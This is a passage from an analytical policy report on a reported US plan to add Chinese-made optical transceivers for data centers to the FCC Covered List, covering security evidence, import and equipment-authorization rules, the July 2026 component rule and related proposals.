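No documented attack through an optical transceiver has come to light. Fusion Worldwide, an electronic component distributor, wrote that nobody had publicly reported a confirmed case of data access involving a Chinese transceiver supplier. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, called the concern valid but "hypothetical at the moment". No independent security examination of Innolight's and Eoptolink's high-speed modules has come to light either. A laboratory could conduct one by buying modules from several production batches, comparing the chips with their published designs, extracting the firmware and feeding malformed identity data to common switches.

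Officials had more evidence when they listed routers. *Firewall Up*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that hackers linked to China exploited weaknesses in widely used routers in the three Typhoon campaigns. This established that attackers use routers to get into American networks, though it did not prove that manufacturers had planted the weaknesses. No comparable evidence about transceivers is public.

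The lack of incidents is some evidence against large-scale data theft but little evidence against dormant sabotage functions. Data centers have used Chinese modules in huge numbers for years, and their operators constantly measure errors and traffic. If modules had been sending out large amounts of data, somebody would probably have noticed. A dormant sabotage function would leave no such trace. The security agencies may also hold classified evidence, but a published determination might describe it only in outline, leaving outsiders little to check.

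### Objections and replies

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, said American officials had offered no evidence that the modules pose the threats they describe, and presented the planned ban as another move against China's AI industry.

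Beijing has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right about the public evidence. American officials could answer that the test under the Secure Networks Act is what equipment is capable of, and that waiting for proof of sabotage would mean acting only after it had happened. That is a fair legal answer, but it is too broad as a policy argument, because almost any part with updatable firmware is capable of some harm, including parts from Taiwan or Texas. Chinese modules differ from the others because Beijing might order their makers to misuse them.

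That chance is hard to estimate. Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and would probably lose most of it if anyone found a hidden function in its products. In peacetime that potential loss gives the company a strong reason to refuse or resist. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing might care little about Innolight's sales, and the company might have no choice.

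Some technical analysts doubt that the device could do much even then. Cignal AI argues that transceivers, unlike Huawei's telecom equipment, have no outside management connection and cannot store or analyze traffic, and concludes there is "no bona fide security risk". Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech told Schuman that a transceiver is "a comparatively dumb device". He thinks security chiefs would do better to spend their money on weaknesses in their software suppliers and login systems.

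Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst whom Schuman also interviewed, takes the opposite view. She points out that modern modules often have firmware, memory and management interfaces, and she worries about compromised updates, manipulated diagnostics and interference during a political crisis. The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Mahapatra judged the *espionage* risk from modules now on sale to be thin, and the engineering supports him. Cignal's broader conclusion does not follow from its points, because a module can fail on a set date without storage or an outside connection.

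Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that he would prefer testing and quality controls to a blanket ban. Testing could catch crude tampering, but a laboratory can open only a sample of devices, and a later update can replace the firmware it approved. Operators could reduce the risk from updates by controlling them themselves. In a comment to the FCC, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposed similar conditions for American companies that use foreign designs. The company would have sole authority to compile, digitally sign and deliver firmware, no third party could send updates, and independent experts would evaluate the device. The foundation proposed these conditions alongside much broader bans and did not apply them to transceivers. Large buyers could demand similar terms from their transceiver suppliers, but these would not remove the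 risk of altered hardware.

### Security and industrial policy

Concerns about tampering often come with two other arguments, that China could stop selling transceivers and that the United States should build up its own manufacturers.

The risk that China could cut off supply does not depend on hidden circuits in the transceivers, and it is better supported by evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation counts eight Chinese companies among the world's ten largest suppliers and describes American dependence on Innolight and Eoptolink as leverage for Beijing. China used its control of rare earths as leverage when it restricted exports in 2025. A determination on transceivers would probably cite this dependence, as the four recent determinations did for the products they covered.

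A ban is an awkward remedy for this danger, since it would itself cut off part of the supply. It could help in the long run if it led American and allied companies to build factories. Until then, data centers would have fewer modules to choose from, and Beijing could retaliate by withholding materials and parts that every manufacturer needs.

China is also strongest in manufacturing, which is not the part of the business that matters most for spying. The market research firm Counterpoint Research describes the supply chain as a mix of Western chip design and large-scale Chinese precision manufacturing. Cignal likewise thinks assembly and testing capacity would be the hardest to replace. New American assembly plants would reduce dependence on China, but most modules would still use the same American signal processor.

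Some reported features of the ban fit the industrial aim better than the security one. A 3.2 Tbps threshold makes little sense as a measure of danger, since a slower module can carry a timer just as well. AsiaOne reports that the threshold would give American optical companies time to expand. Limiting the ban to new models would also leave every Chinese module now in use in place, still receiving firmware from its manufacturer. Officials could reply that nobody can replace the existing modules quickly, and that stopping the dependence from growing is sensible. That is a reasonable argument for phasing in a restriction, but it also implies that they do not consider the present danger urgent.

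Whether the entry is based on the producer or the place of production would reveal more about the motive for the ban. In *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that a listing on the recent pattern would cover all foreign-produced transceivers, including American designs assembled abroad. Barring a module that an American company makes in Malaysia is easier to justify as a way to move factories to the United States than as a defense against Chinese sabotage. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, criticized the router listing on the same grounds, calling it economic nationalism that did nothing for cybersecurity.

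The Senate bill matches the security argument more closely. It names Innolight and Eoptolink, applies only to sensitive government systems, allows five years to find other suppliers and permits waivers. Its sponsors also hope it will help domestic industry. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said it would give American manufacturers, including those in his state, "the opportunity to step up, build more of this technology at home, and compete".

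## How a listing stops imports

A Covered List entry stops imports indirectly, by blocking the equipment authorization that older rules require for most imports into the United States.

### From the list to the border

Section 302 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 302a) lets the FCC regulate devices that can emit enough radio-frequency energy to interfere with radio communications. Under it, "No person shall manufacture, import, sell, offer for sale, or ship" a device that fails to comply with those regulations. This prohibition makes an import illegal, and it applies to the importer as well as the manufacturer.

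The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 linked equipment authorization to national security. The FCC had proposed in June 2021 to stop authorizing equipment on the Covered List. Five months later Congress ordered it to do so, citing the FCC's proceeding by docket number. According to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the July order on components, the Act bars the agency from reviewing or approving applications for listed equipment. Once listed, a Chinese transceiver could not be approved even if it passed every interference test.

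Three FCC regulations put this into practice. Section 2.903 bars listed equipment from obtaining an equipment authorization. Section 2.803 prohibits marketing a device without a required authorization, and "marketing" includes advertising a device or importing it for sale. Section 2.1204 sets the conditions for importing radio-frequency devices, and each device must meet at least one. For commercial shipments, the usual condition is a valid authorization.

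The import rule is especially important for transceivers because it applies whether or not the buyer plans to resell them. A cloud company that buys modules from a factory in China and installs them in its own data center could argue that the marketing rule does not apply to it, because it is not importing them for sale.

Enforcement at the port relies heavily on the importer. CustomsMobile (2026), a customs reference site, reproduces the rules, under which the importer, the final recipient or their customs broker decides which import condition a device meets. Whoever makes that decision must produce supporting documents if the government asks within a year of entry. Customs can refuse a shipment that meets none of the conditions, or order it back to the port, and the importer may face civil or criminal penalties.

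### Certification and SDoC

Certification, one of the FCC's two authorization procedures, is for devices that transmit radio signals on purpose, such as phones and Wi-Fi routers (Lerman Senter, *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, 2026). An accredited laboratory tests a sample, and an FCC-recognized certification body reviews the results. An approved model receives an FCC ID, a code that appears on the device and in a public database.

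The Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) is for devices that emit radio-frequency energy only as a by-product. The FCC created it by merging two older forms of self-approval (Federal Register, 2017). The responsible company tests the device or hires a laboratory to do so, keeps the results and declares that the device complies. It sends the FCC nothing unless the agency asks. The company must be in the United States, so the importer is normally responsible for a foreign-made module.

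A transceiver would normally use SDoC because its laser sends light, not radio waves. The eCFR's *§ 15.3 Definitions* (2026), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets the upper limit of radio-frequency energy at 3 million megahertz. The infrared light in a data center's fibers has a frequency more than sixty times higher.

The government has already listed some inverters, a type of product that can use this lighter procedure. SGS, a testing company, verified a family of solar inverters under SDoC (*FCC-Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, 2024). The July listing still blocks new inverters that fall under the entry and lack a Conditional Approval, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

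SDoC is harder to police than certification, though, because the FCC keeps no database of SDoC devices and customs officers have no FCC ID to look up. The eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* (2026) requires the company to keep a signed statement that no producer named on the Covered List made the device, but the statement does not cover location-based entries. If the planned ban applied to all transceivers made in China without naming any company, an importer could truthfully sign this statement for a banned module, but the import would still be illegal.

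Naming a manufacturer would also affect products that its entry does not cover, because a company on the Covered List cannot use the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) for any of its equipment. If the FCC listed Zhongji Innolight's transceivers of 3.2 Tbps and above, for example, the company's new 800G modules would remain legal, but each would need certification, which involves an accredited laboratory and an outside reviewer.

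### Does a plug-in module need its own authorization?

A manufacturer could argue that none of this applies to a transceiver because it is only a part of a switch or server. There is no known FCC ruling on optical modules, so the answer depends on the definitions.

Under § 15.3(k), a "digital device" is an unintentional radiator that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9 kilohertz (9,000 cycles per second). An unintentional radiator generates radio-frequency energy for its own use, or sends it along wires to other equipment, but is not meant to broadcast it. An 800G module easily meets this definition because the electrical signal on each of its lanes changes about 50 billion times a second. The eCFR's *§ 15.101 Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* (2026) requires an authorization before anyone markets such a device, unless an exemption applies.

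The exemptions in § 15.103 are unlikely to cover optical transceivers. One is for digital devices that never exceed 1.705 megahertz and do not draw power from the mains, and a transceiver runs many thousands of times faster. Another, in govinfo's 2021 copy of the section, is for "passive add-on devices", some of which contain a simple circuit that converts a signal into the required format. A lawyer might compare a transceiver to these because it also converts signals, but it has a processor that reconstructs the data and a microcontroller with its own firmware. FindLaw's *Exempted devices* (2025) shows that a device with several functions is exempt only if all of them qualify.

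A better argument for the manufacturer is that a transceiver is a subassembly, an internal part of a digital device that generally needs no authorization of its own. FindLaw's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* (2025) defines a subassembly as a part "enclosed solely within the enclosure housing the digital device" and excludes peripheral devices. A transceiver slides into a port with one end exposed for the fiber, so whether the switch's case "encloses" it is debatable.

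The definition of a peripheral device probably settles the matter. It includes anything connected outside a digital device, and also any internal device "that connects the digital device to an external device by wire or cable". A transceiver does exactly that, so it makes little difference whether it counts as inside or outside the switch. The manufacturer could still argue that a peripheral exchanges data with a "central processing unit", whereas most traffic in a switch goes through a separate switching chip. This is a fair reading, but it is weaker for a module in a server's network card, whose data does go to the server's processor.

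The import rules lead to the same result. They exempt subassemblies and components, but not devices that are subject to the marketing rules on their own. If a module needs its own authorization before a company can sell it, it also needs that authorization to be imported.

Whether transceivers were already exempt from equipment authorization matters less for listed products, because a listing would end any exemption. The FCC decided in 2022 that equipment that lacks an authorization because of a listing "could not avail itself of exemptions from equipment authorization requirements", according to paragraph 5 of the July order. Section 2.903 now covers equipment that would otherwise be exempt.

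A manufacturer could still argue that a mere part is not *exempt* equipment, because the authorization system never covered it. The FCC may have had this kind of problem in mind in July, when it proposed to extend § 2.903 to "all equipment" and asked whether any category falls outside the present wording. A transceiver very probably needs its own authorization, but the FCC could remove the doubt by saying so when it publishes a listing.

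### Why existing models could keep coming

Morrison Foerster notes that a listing leaves existing authorizations in force, but any new model or variant needs a new authorization. Authorizations do not expire, and an SDoC covers every later unit that is "identical" to the tested sample, apart from normal variation in mass production. A factory could therefore keep making a 2025 module for years after a listing and legally ship it to the United States. In July the FCC asked whether authorizations should lapse after a period such as ten years, but most operators would probably have moved to faster modules by then.

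The date of an SDoC could be disputed, since the proof is in the company's own files. These must include the test date, the laboratory's name, drawings or photographs of the setup and a signed report. The FCC can demand the records and may fine a company that does not respond within 21 days. It can also revoke an authorization if the records contain false statements. These penalties should discourage manufacturers from backdating tests, but the FCC would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

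The procedure also gives manufacturers a way to prepare. A company that uses SDoC does not need anyone's approval, so Chinese manufacturers and their American importers have been able since August to test every model that is close to production. Testing would protect only finished designs, because units sold later must match the tested sample. The FCC might also argue that a declaration is incomplete until the company first imports or markets the product, since the signed statement about Covered List producers must be true on that date.

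### Changes to hardware and firmware

Manufacturers may normally make minor changes to a certified device without a new approval. The FCC calls these permissive changes, and since October 2025 it has not allowed them for listed equipment. In its July order, the FCC clarified that this prohibition also covers changes that would turn an unlisted device into a listed one, giving the example of moving a drone's production from the United States to a foreign factory. An American-made transceiver could likewise lose its protection if its production moved abroad.

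The rules are less clear for SDoC devices. Each unit must be identical to the one tested, but the company has to re-evaluate the device only if a change makes its emissions worse. A manufacturer could argue that it may replace a chip as long as emissions stay the same. The FCC's language suggests otherwise, because it applies the ban to any "change in the design, circuitry or construction" of an authorized device. The manufacturer might win this argument over a minor part, but it would have much more trouble with a part as central as the signal processor.

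This weakens the protection for existing models. Chip suppliers discontinue products, and a manufacturer that cannot alter a module may be unable to build it once a single part is gone. The FCC granted router companies hardware waivers for this reason, but the waivers last only one year, and the companies had to petition for them and show that the shortages were unavoidable.

The FCC has since proposed a standing rule for such cases. A manufacturer could replace one component with another in the same position if the change reduced harm to consumers and did not improve the device's capability. But the draft's conditions are contradictory. The FCC presents them as limits on changes to equipment in location-based entries, yet one condition requires the device to be in a producer-based entry. Transceiver makers therefore cannot tell whether the rule would help them.

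Firmware updates for listed products depend on waivers from the FCC's engineering office. According to *It Happened* (2026), the law firm Stoel Rives' account of the inverter listing, the waiver for inverters and robots lets manufacturers issue updates until at least 1 January 2029 to fix security flaws and keep the devices working. The FCC has proposed making this permission permanent for all listed equipment that is already authorized.

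Data center operators would want the same waiver for transceivers. They might not need one, because the two rules that the engineering office waived mainly concern certified devices, and most transceivers use SDoC. But few operators would want to risk being wrong about that when a large cluster has hundreds of thousands of modules. The wording might also need to change, because the existing waivers cover updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", and the buyers of high-speed transceivers are mostly companies.

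### Stopping models that already have an authorization

In October 2025, the FCC gave itself a separate power to stop the import and sale of listed equipment that it had authorized earlier. Under § 2.939(e), two FCC offices must first publish a notice in which they identify the devices and assess the security risk and the effects on the economy and supply chains. The public then has at least 30 days to comment before the offices decide and give their reasons.

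The first proposal to use this power, in docket 26-72, appeared in the Federal Register on 6 April 2026. The FCC's *Seeking Comment on Prohibiting Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications* (2026) set a 6 May deadline for comments. According to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes expanding Chinese tech gear crackdown* (2026), the FCC had tentatively concluded that the ban was necessary, and could apply it as soon as an order was final "to avoid a rush to import new devices". Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, had already sued over the October rule that created the power.

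This proposal could not stop imports of existing transceivers, because it covers only equipment that was on the Covered List by the end of 2024 (Pillsbury, 2026). The FCC would have to list transceivers first and then open another proceeding. In that proceeding it would have to consider the damage to supply chains, which it does not have to do when listing equipment. Data center operators could submit evidence of how many Chinese modules they need, and the comment period would give them at least a month to stock up. The FCC has little reason to start such a proceeding while American data centers still depend on these modules.

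### Three shipments after a listing

Suppose the government lists all transceivers made in China, with no speed threshold and no named companies. A month later, three shipments from one Chinese factory reach the port of Los Angeles.

The first shipment contains an 800G module for which the importer completed an SDoC in 2025. The customs broker can rely on the condition for devices with a valid authorization, and the shipment should enter even though the factory built these units after the listing, provided they are identical to the sample tested in 2025. The importer should have the test report ready in case the government asks.

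Another shipment contains what looks like the same module, but the factory has fitted a new signal processor. The 2025 declaration covers only identical units, and the listing prevents the importer from making a new declaration. The shipment therefore cannot enter, even if the new chip is American and better than the old one. An officer at the port would have trouble noticing the difference, since the case and label might be unchanged. The FCC would more likely discover it later, from the company's records or by opening a module.

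The last shipment is a new 1.6T model that has never had an authorization and cannot get one, so the importer cannot bring it in for ordinary use without a Conditional Approval. The import rules still contain some narrow exceptions that, as the FCC acknowledges, apply to listed equipment as they do to any other. For example, a company may import up to 4,000 units of a model for testing and product development if it does not offer them for sale. The FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40 for listed equipment. Even 4,000 modules would be less than 1% of what a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could need.

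The reported 3.2 Tbps threshold would change the outcome because the altered 800G module and the new 1.6T model both fall below it. The importer could test them, make new declarations and bring them in as before.

The result could also differ if the factory shipped the 1.6T module inside a finished switch. The import would then be a switch with a Chinese part, and the FCC's rules for components would determine whether the agency could block it.

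## The July 2026 rule on components, and the proposals opened for comment with it

The FCC's rule on components is already in force and is separate from the planned ban. The commissioners adopted it on 22 July 2026 in document FCC 26-50, part of ET Docket 21-232, the proceeding on equipment authorization and national security that the agency opened in 2021. The same document contains a further notice of proposed rulemaking (a further notice), in which the FCC proposed more rules and invited comment. Those proposals are not binding unless the commissioners vote to adopt them.

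The component rule, the proposals and the planned ban are easy to confuse. The headline of CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) could suggest that the rule covers every Chinese supplier. The further notice appeared in the Federal Register on 7 August, three days after Reuters's first story, with the label "Proposed rule", a docket number and a deadline, according to the register's entry for the FCC (2026). Anyone who searched that month for an FCC proposal about Chinese hardware would have found this notice, but it did not propose a ban on Chinese transceivers.

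All three commissioners approved the document, according to a July FCC news release (2026). The component rule closes what the agency calls a loophole. Huawei had been unable to get new equipment authorized since 2022, but another company could still get approval for a device containing a Huawei chip. In October 2025 the FCC stopped this for modular transmitters, the ready-made radio units that manufacturers build into wireless products. The July rule extends the ban to what Chairman Carr called "basically any 'smart' component".

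### What counts as a component

The FCC counts a part as a "logic-bearing hardware component" if it uses digital techniques with timing signals above 9,000 cycles per second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The part can be anything from a single chip to a complete module.

An optical transceiver easily meets this definition, and so do some of its parts. The signal processor qualifies by itself, as does the microcontroller, whose clock normally runs at millions of cycles per second. Some newer modules have no signal processor because the switch processes the signal instead, but they still need a microcontroller, so they qualify too.

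The laser and the light detector in a transceiver are probably not logic-bearing components. The FCC explains that a bare motor falls outside the definition, while the circuit board that controls it will usually fall inside. The same reasoning would exclude a laser but include a digital chip that controls it. A transceiver maker could therefore buy plain lasers from a company on the Covered List without breaking this rule.

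When the FCC asked in October 2025 whether to bar logic-bearing parts from listed companies, several trade groups and companies objected to the term "logic-bearing". CTIA wrote that manufacturers could not tell from it which equipment the FCC would refuse, and Garmin asked for bright-line rules. The FCC then borrowed most of the wording from its existing definition of a digital device and told its engineering office to answer questions about particular parts. This removed much of the vagueness but made the term broader. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026) that only "dumb" parts are exempt.

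The September reports that the final rule had left out transceivers were therefore wrong about the definition, which does not mention transceivers because it does not list any products. The rule still does not apply to Innolight or Eoptolink, because neither company is on the Covered List.

### Whose components the rule reaches

The FCC will refuse to authorize a device that contains a logic-bearing component from a company named on the Covered List, but only if it would also have refused the device had that company made all of it. The second condition limits the rule to the types of device that the company's entry on the list covers.

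If an American manufacturer fits a Huawei transceiver into a switch for telephone networks, the FCC must now refuse the switch, because Huawei's entry covers its telecommunications equipment and the FCC would refuse the same switch if Huawei had made it. A washing machine with a Huawei chip would probably remain legal, because a washing machine is not telecommunications equipment even when Huawei makes it. It is less certain that the FCC must refuse a switch designed only for private data centers, although such a switch does much the same job as the telephone switch.

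Hikvision's equipment, by contrast, is on the list only for certain uses, such as guarding government buildings, so the FCC could authorize a device with a Hikvision component for other uses after approving a compliance plan from Hikvision. The rule does not affect components from companies listed only for their services, such as several Chinese telephone carriers.

The immediate effect on most data centers is probably small. Huawei could not get new transceivers authorized under its own name even before July, and operators usually buy switches and pluggable modules separately. The rule matters more when a manufacturer builds optical parts permanently into a switch, or when another company's transceiver contains a Huawei part.

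That last case could affect Innolight and Eoptolink even now. If either company used a signal processor from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, the FCC could treat the whole module as equipment it would have refused from Huawei. A module with a Marvell or Broadcom processor and no other parts from listed companies would pass.

In October 2025 the FCC asked whether to adopt a much wider rule, barring components from any company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. China is classed as a foreign adversary, so the rule would have covered every company based there. Feith and Sobolik of the Hudson Institute had proposed it. In July 2026 the FCC declined to adopt it, citing little support in the record and the "enormous practical challenges" that other commenters had described, but it reserved the right to return to the idea in a later order.

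The FCC may therefore have another route to a transceiver ban. In the July order it claimed authority for the component rule under the Communications Act as well as the Covered List statutes. If that claim holds, the commissioners could try to bar transceivers from Chinese companies without waiting for a national security determination. But they would need to vote on such a rule and explain it, and they would have to narrow the October proposal a great deal to cover only transceivers. A Covered List entry would be quicker and fits Reuters's description better.

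### If the government names a transceiver maker

If a new entry named Innolight, the component rule would apply to the company without another vote, but the rule's scope would depend on the entry's wording.

An entry for "optical transceivers produced by Innolight" would block new Innolight modules. It would also block another company's module that contained a logic-bearing Innolight part, because the FCC would refuse the same module if Innolight made it. But the component rule would not block a switch with an Innolight transceiver inside, because the list would not cover a switch even if Innolight made it.

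An entry for all "communications equipment" from Innolight would be far more severe. The FCC would refuse to authorize a switch made by Innolight, so every switch maker seeking a new authorization would have to keep Innolight's parts out of its product. The agencies used a similarly broad description for the drone maker DJI in December 2025.

### Why location-based entries are different

Paragraph 37 of the order limits the component rule to companies identified on the Covered List. The rule does not apply to a company merely because it makes a product abroad that is covered by a location-based entry. Netgear, for example, makes routers abroad, but that does not bring its other components under the rule.

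The main reason is that the test needs a named producer. The FCC can ask whether it would refuse a switch if Huawei had made it, but it can't apply the test with a foreign country in place of a company. The FCC also wanted every component ban to rest on a specific national security determination. The agencies that listed foreign routers had found a risk in routers made abroad, but had not made a finding covering every chip from the same companies.

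If the planned ban covered all transceivers made in China but named no company, the component rule would not stop a new switch containing one. The older rule on modular transmitters would not stop it either, because an optical transceiver is not a radio unit.

Importers might not be able to exploit this by plugging banned modules into switches before shipping them. A pluggable module very probably needs its own equipment authorization, and the FCC could argue that it remains a separate device even when plugged into a switch. That argument is much weaker when the optical parts are built permanently into the switch. To cover those products, officials would probably have to include them in the determination, as they included critical components in the drone determination.

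### The start date and the first two products

The component rule took effect on 13 October 2026. It applies only to new authorizations, so companies can keep selling and importing already authorized devices. The FCC refused a long transition because it feared that manufacturers would use the time to flood the market.

The rule exempted applications that were already pending on its start date. This helps companies that use certification but is of little use to most transceiver makers, because they file no application under the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) procedure.

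The FCC first enforced the rule on 22 October. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the agency had barred a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera that both contained HiSilicon chips. HiSilicon had advertised its products as "designed for the surveillance market", with built-in detection of human faces.

These were easy cases, because video products and an openly advertised surveillance chip are close to what the Huawei entry already covered. They show that the FCC will act on a single chip inside another company's product, and that it was ready to do so within nine days. They are weaker evidence of how the agency would treat data center equipment, where the part might be a tiny microcontroller and no outside reviewer sees the design.

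Manufacturers also have to work out which suppliers to avoid. The Huawei entry covers subsidiaries and affiliates, but no central list names every company whose parts can trigger the rule, as Wiley points out in its *Covered List Roundup*. The FCC requires companies on the Covered List to report their affiliates, but this does not help a switch maker check a small chip supplier in Shenzhen.

### Two kinds of Covered List entry

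In the further notice, the FCC proposes to divide the Covered List into producer-based and location-based entries, with separate rules for each. As an administrative change, staff would redesign the web page with two columns. The more important change is a new term, "Covered List sector", for a category of equipment that is on the list in whole or in part.

Every device in such a sector would need certification, wherever it was made. If the government listed foreign-made transceivers, an American company that built its modules in Texas could no longer use the SDoC.

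Slower modules might need certification even if the list included a speed threshold, because the proposed definition covers a category "the entirety of which or a subset of which" is on the list. If officials listed only transceivers of 3.2 Tbps and above, the FCC could still treat all optical transceivers as the sector and require certification for a new 800G module. The FCC asks whether to exempt trusted products, or to apply the requirement only to equipment from foreign adversary countries, and either change would matter a great deal to American manufacturers.

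The split would help operators of undersea cables, which also carry data as light. The FCC's conditions for cable licenses forbid operators from adding Covered List equipment to their systems, so a listing of foreign transceivers could restrict what they install as well as what they import. Under the proposal, a location-based entry would restrict what cable operators install only if the determination referred specifically to threats to undersea cables.

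The FCC also proposes to define "produced in a foreign country" in its rules, and asks whether to apply the definition to future entries. The definition would combine the Buy American standard with a test about foreign design. The draft joins the two tests with the words "either" and "and", so a manufacturer cannot tell whether a product must fail one or both to count as foreign.

### Bills of materials

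The FCC proposes that applicants for certification submit two bills of materials, one listing all of a product's hardware and the other all of its software, and update them within 30 days of a change. Applicants would have to name the producer of each component, where that company made it, and what share of the total component value came from each place.

The agency had in mind the recent case of Odyssey Robot, a drone company alleged to have falsely described foreign-made drones as American. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which said it had not assembled the drones. On 21 July the FCC ordered Odyssey to explain why it should keep its authorizations.

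In this part of the notice, the FCC asks whether, as a cheaper alternative to listing every component, it should require information only about critical ones, "such as modular transmitters and IoT modules, semiconductors, and optical transceivers" (IoT modules connect everyday devices to the internet). A manufacturer would then have to disclose who made the transceiver in its product, but could omit minor parts such as screws.

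The FCC estimates that a hardware list would cost up to $10,000 per product and that about half of applicants already keep suitable records. In the earlier round of comments, the telecommunications company Somos said such lists were common practice, while Hikvision argued that tracing the origin of every part would be unworkable. Both can be right, since a large switch maker may already have the records and a small importer may not.

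The proposal has a gap for data centers. It applies to certification, but a switch without a radio normally uses the SDoC, as a transceiver does. The FCC would learn little about the optical parts in these switches unless it also required certification for them or collected the lists through an SDoC register.

### Registering SDoC devices

The FCC proposes a register of devices that use the SDoC. Each device would receive a public identification number, which the company would display on the device or its packaging and in online listings.

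The agency decided against this in 1996, when it trusted companies to test their products properly and its database could not hold the information. It no longer assumes that testing is done properly. In the year before the notice, it removed 28 organizations from the authorization system for improper conduct or for posing a security risk.

A register would affect transceiver makers more than most of the other proposals. Customs officers could look up a module, and the registration date would make it much harder to backdate a declaration after a listing. The FCC might also learn for the first time how many models Chinese companies have ready for the American market. The draft requires registration "prior to marketing" but does not specify what happens to models already on sale. The FCC also asks whether to limit the register to Covered List sectors.

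In July, eBay and the technology trade group CCIA told the FCC that they could not easily display SDoC information because there was no central database of it. The FCC dropped the requirement to display it from the final rule, then asked in the further notice whether to bring it back.

### Wider bans on components

The FCC also proposes to refuse any device with a component from a company on the Covered List, even if the part contains no logic. It asks whether it has the power to include screws and nails. A milder version would let an applicant show that a particular part was harmless. Another proposal would bar devices with software or firmware from listed companies.

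This is hard to reconcile with the July order. There the FCC rejected a ban on all components, including firmware and software, because it could cause "major supply chain disruption" with too little benefit to security. A few dozen paragraphs later, the FCC proposes something very similar and estimates the cost at under $50 million a year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies had asked for a ban on all components in the earlier round, while the Information Technology Industry Council warned against including harmless ones.

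None of this would affect Innolight or Eoptolink while they are not on the list. If the government added them, the ban on all components would cover their lasers and other simple parts, and the ban on firmware could cover an American module that runs code written by either company.

### Fewer ways to import listed equipment

For Covered List equipment, the FCC also proposes to replace the general import exceptions, such as those for testing and trade shows, with a short list. A company could import this equipment if it has a valid earlier authorization, or if it is for re-export, for the exclusive use of the US government, or for developing products for the government. A company could also import up to 40 units of a model for testing, or more with approval from the head of the FCC's engineering office.

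A limit of forty units may be enough for testing drones, but a single 51.2 Tbps switch takes 64 modules of 800G, so an operator could not fill even one switch to test how the modules behave together. The present limit of 4,000 is enough to fill more than sixty switches. Under the lower limit, a company that hoped to qualify a Chinese module while its Conditional Approval was pending would probably need special permission.

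The exception for government use is odd if the aim is to keep risky modules out of sensitive networks, but the FCC has little choice because the exception reflects an exemption in the Communications Act. The Senate bill on transceivers in government systems would address those purchases directly.

### Comments and present status

Comments on the further notice were due by 8 September 2026 and replies by 21 September. Much of the debate had already taken place in comments on the October 2025 notice, where security analysts wanted broader bans and most manufacturers wanted narrower ones.

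On 13 August, the FCC's *Erratum* (2026) corrected many errors in the rules and proposals, but it did not settle how companies could update equipment that the FCC had authorized before a listing covered it. One corrected draft still allows updates only for equipment in producer-based entries, while another has no such limit. The *Covered List Roundup* described permanent rules on such updates as still pending on 27 October, and no later order adopting any of the proposals has been found.

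Companies can still argue their case to the FCC after the deadline if they add a copy or summary of their arguments to the public record, normally within two business days. Such arguments can lead the FCC to change its rules. In July, after it released a draft order, online marketplaces and trade groups objected to the new duties the order would place on them, and the agency narrowed those duties in six ways before the vote.

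## Which products and companies the ban could cover

Reuters's sources described a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers for data centers, and in November two sources said officials were considering a threshold of 3.2 Tbps. Officials need to define "new", "Chinese" and "data center". Depending on the wording, the planned ban could affect none of the products that companies now buy in volume, or it could affect nearly every new module made outside the United States.

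The final wording of the entry could leave out the limit to data centers. Telephone and internet companies also use optical transceivers, including "coherent" modules, which encode data in several properties of the light so that it can travel long distances. Cignal AI expects little effect on these because the leading suppliers, such as Marvell, Acacia and Ciena, are not Chinese and make their modules outside China. Those facts would give the suppliers little protection if the entry covered all foreign production and did not mention data centers. Officials could limit the entry by use, as they did with home routers.

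### The 3.2 Tbps threshold

The threshold first appeared in Morgan Stanley's October note, and neither that note nor the sources in AsiaOne described it as settled. Morgan Stanley and Cignal AI both expect significant production of the products it would cover only from 2028, so if a ban with this threshold were published in December 2026, more than a year would pass before it blocked any high-volume product.

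Cloud companies choose suppliers for a new generation of modules well before they order in bulk, so the ban could influence their choices before bulk orders begin. According to *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, Zhongji Innolight is already developing 3.2T modules and has sent some next-generation samples to important customers. Its American competitor Coherent demonstrated a 3.2T module in September. A cloud company planning a cluster for 2028 would have little reason to spend 2027 testing an Innolight module that it could not import.

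Officials would also have to specify how to measure speed, much as they did when they defined advanced robots. That definition requires a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second "in either direction", according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The optical industry counts only one direction. If a determination counted both directions together, a 1.6T module would count as 3.2 Tbps, and the ban would cover a product that data centers are buying now.

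Even with a clear threshold, manufacturers could still sell modules that fall below it. Innolight has said publicly it is taking part in a Google project for 2.4T modules, which would remain legal. Manufacturers could also offer two 1.6T modules instead of one 3.2T module, although these would take up more of the switch's front panel.

Without a threshold, the ban would affect redesigned modules almost immediately. Cignal AI expects many revisions to 1.6T modules, which are still at an early stage, and another round of cost reductions for 800G modules.

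### What would make a transceiver Chinese

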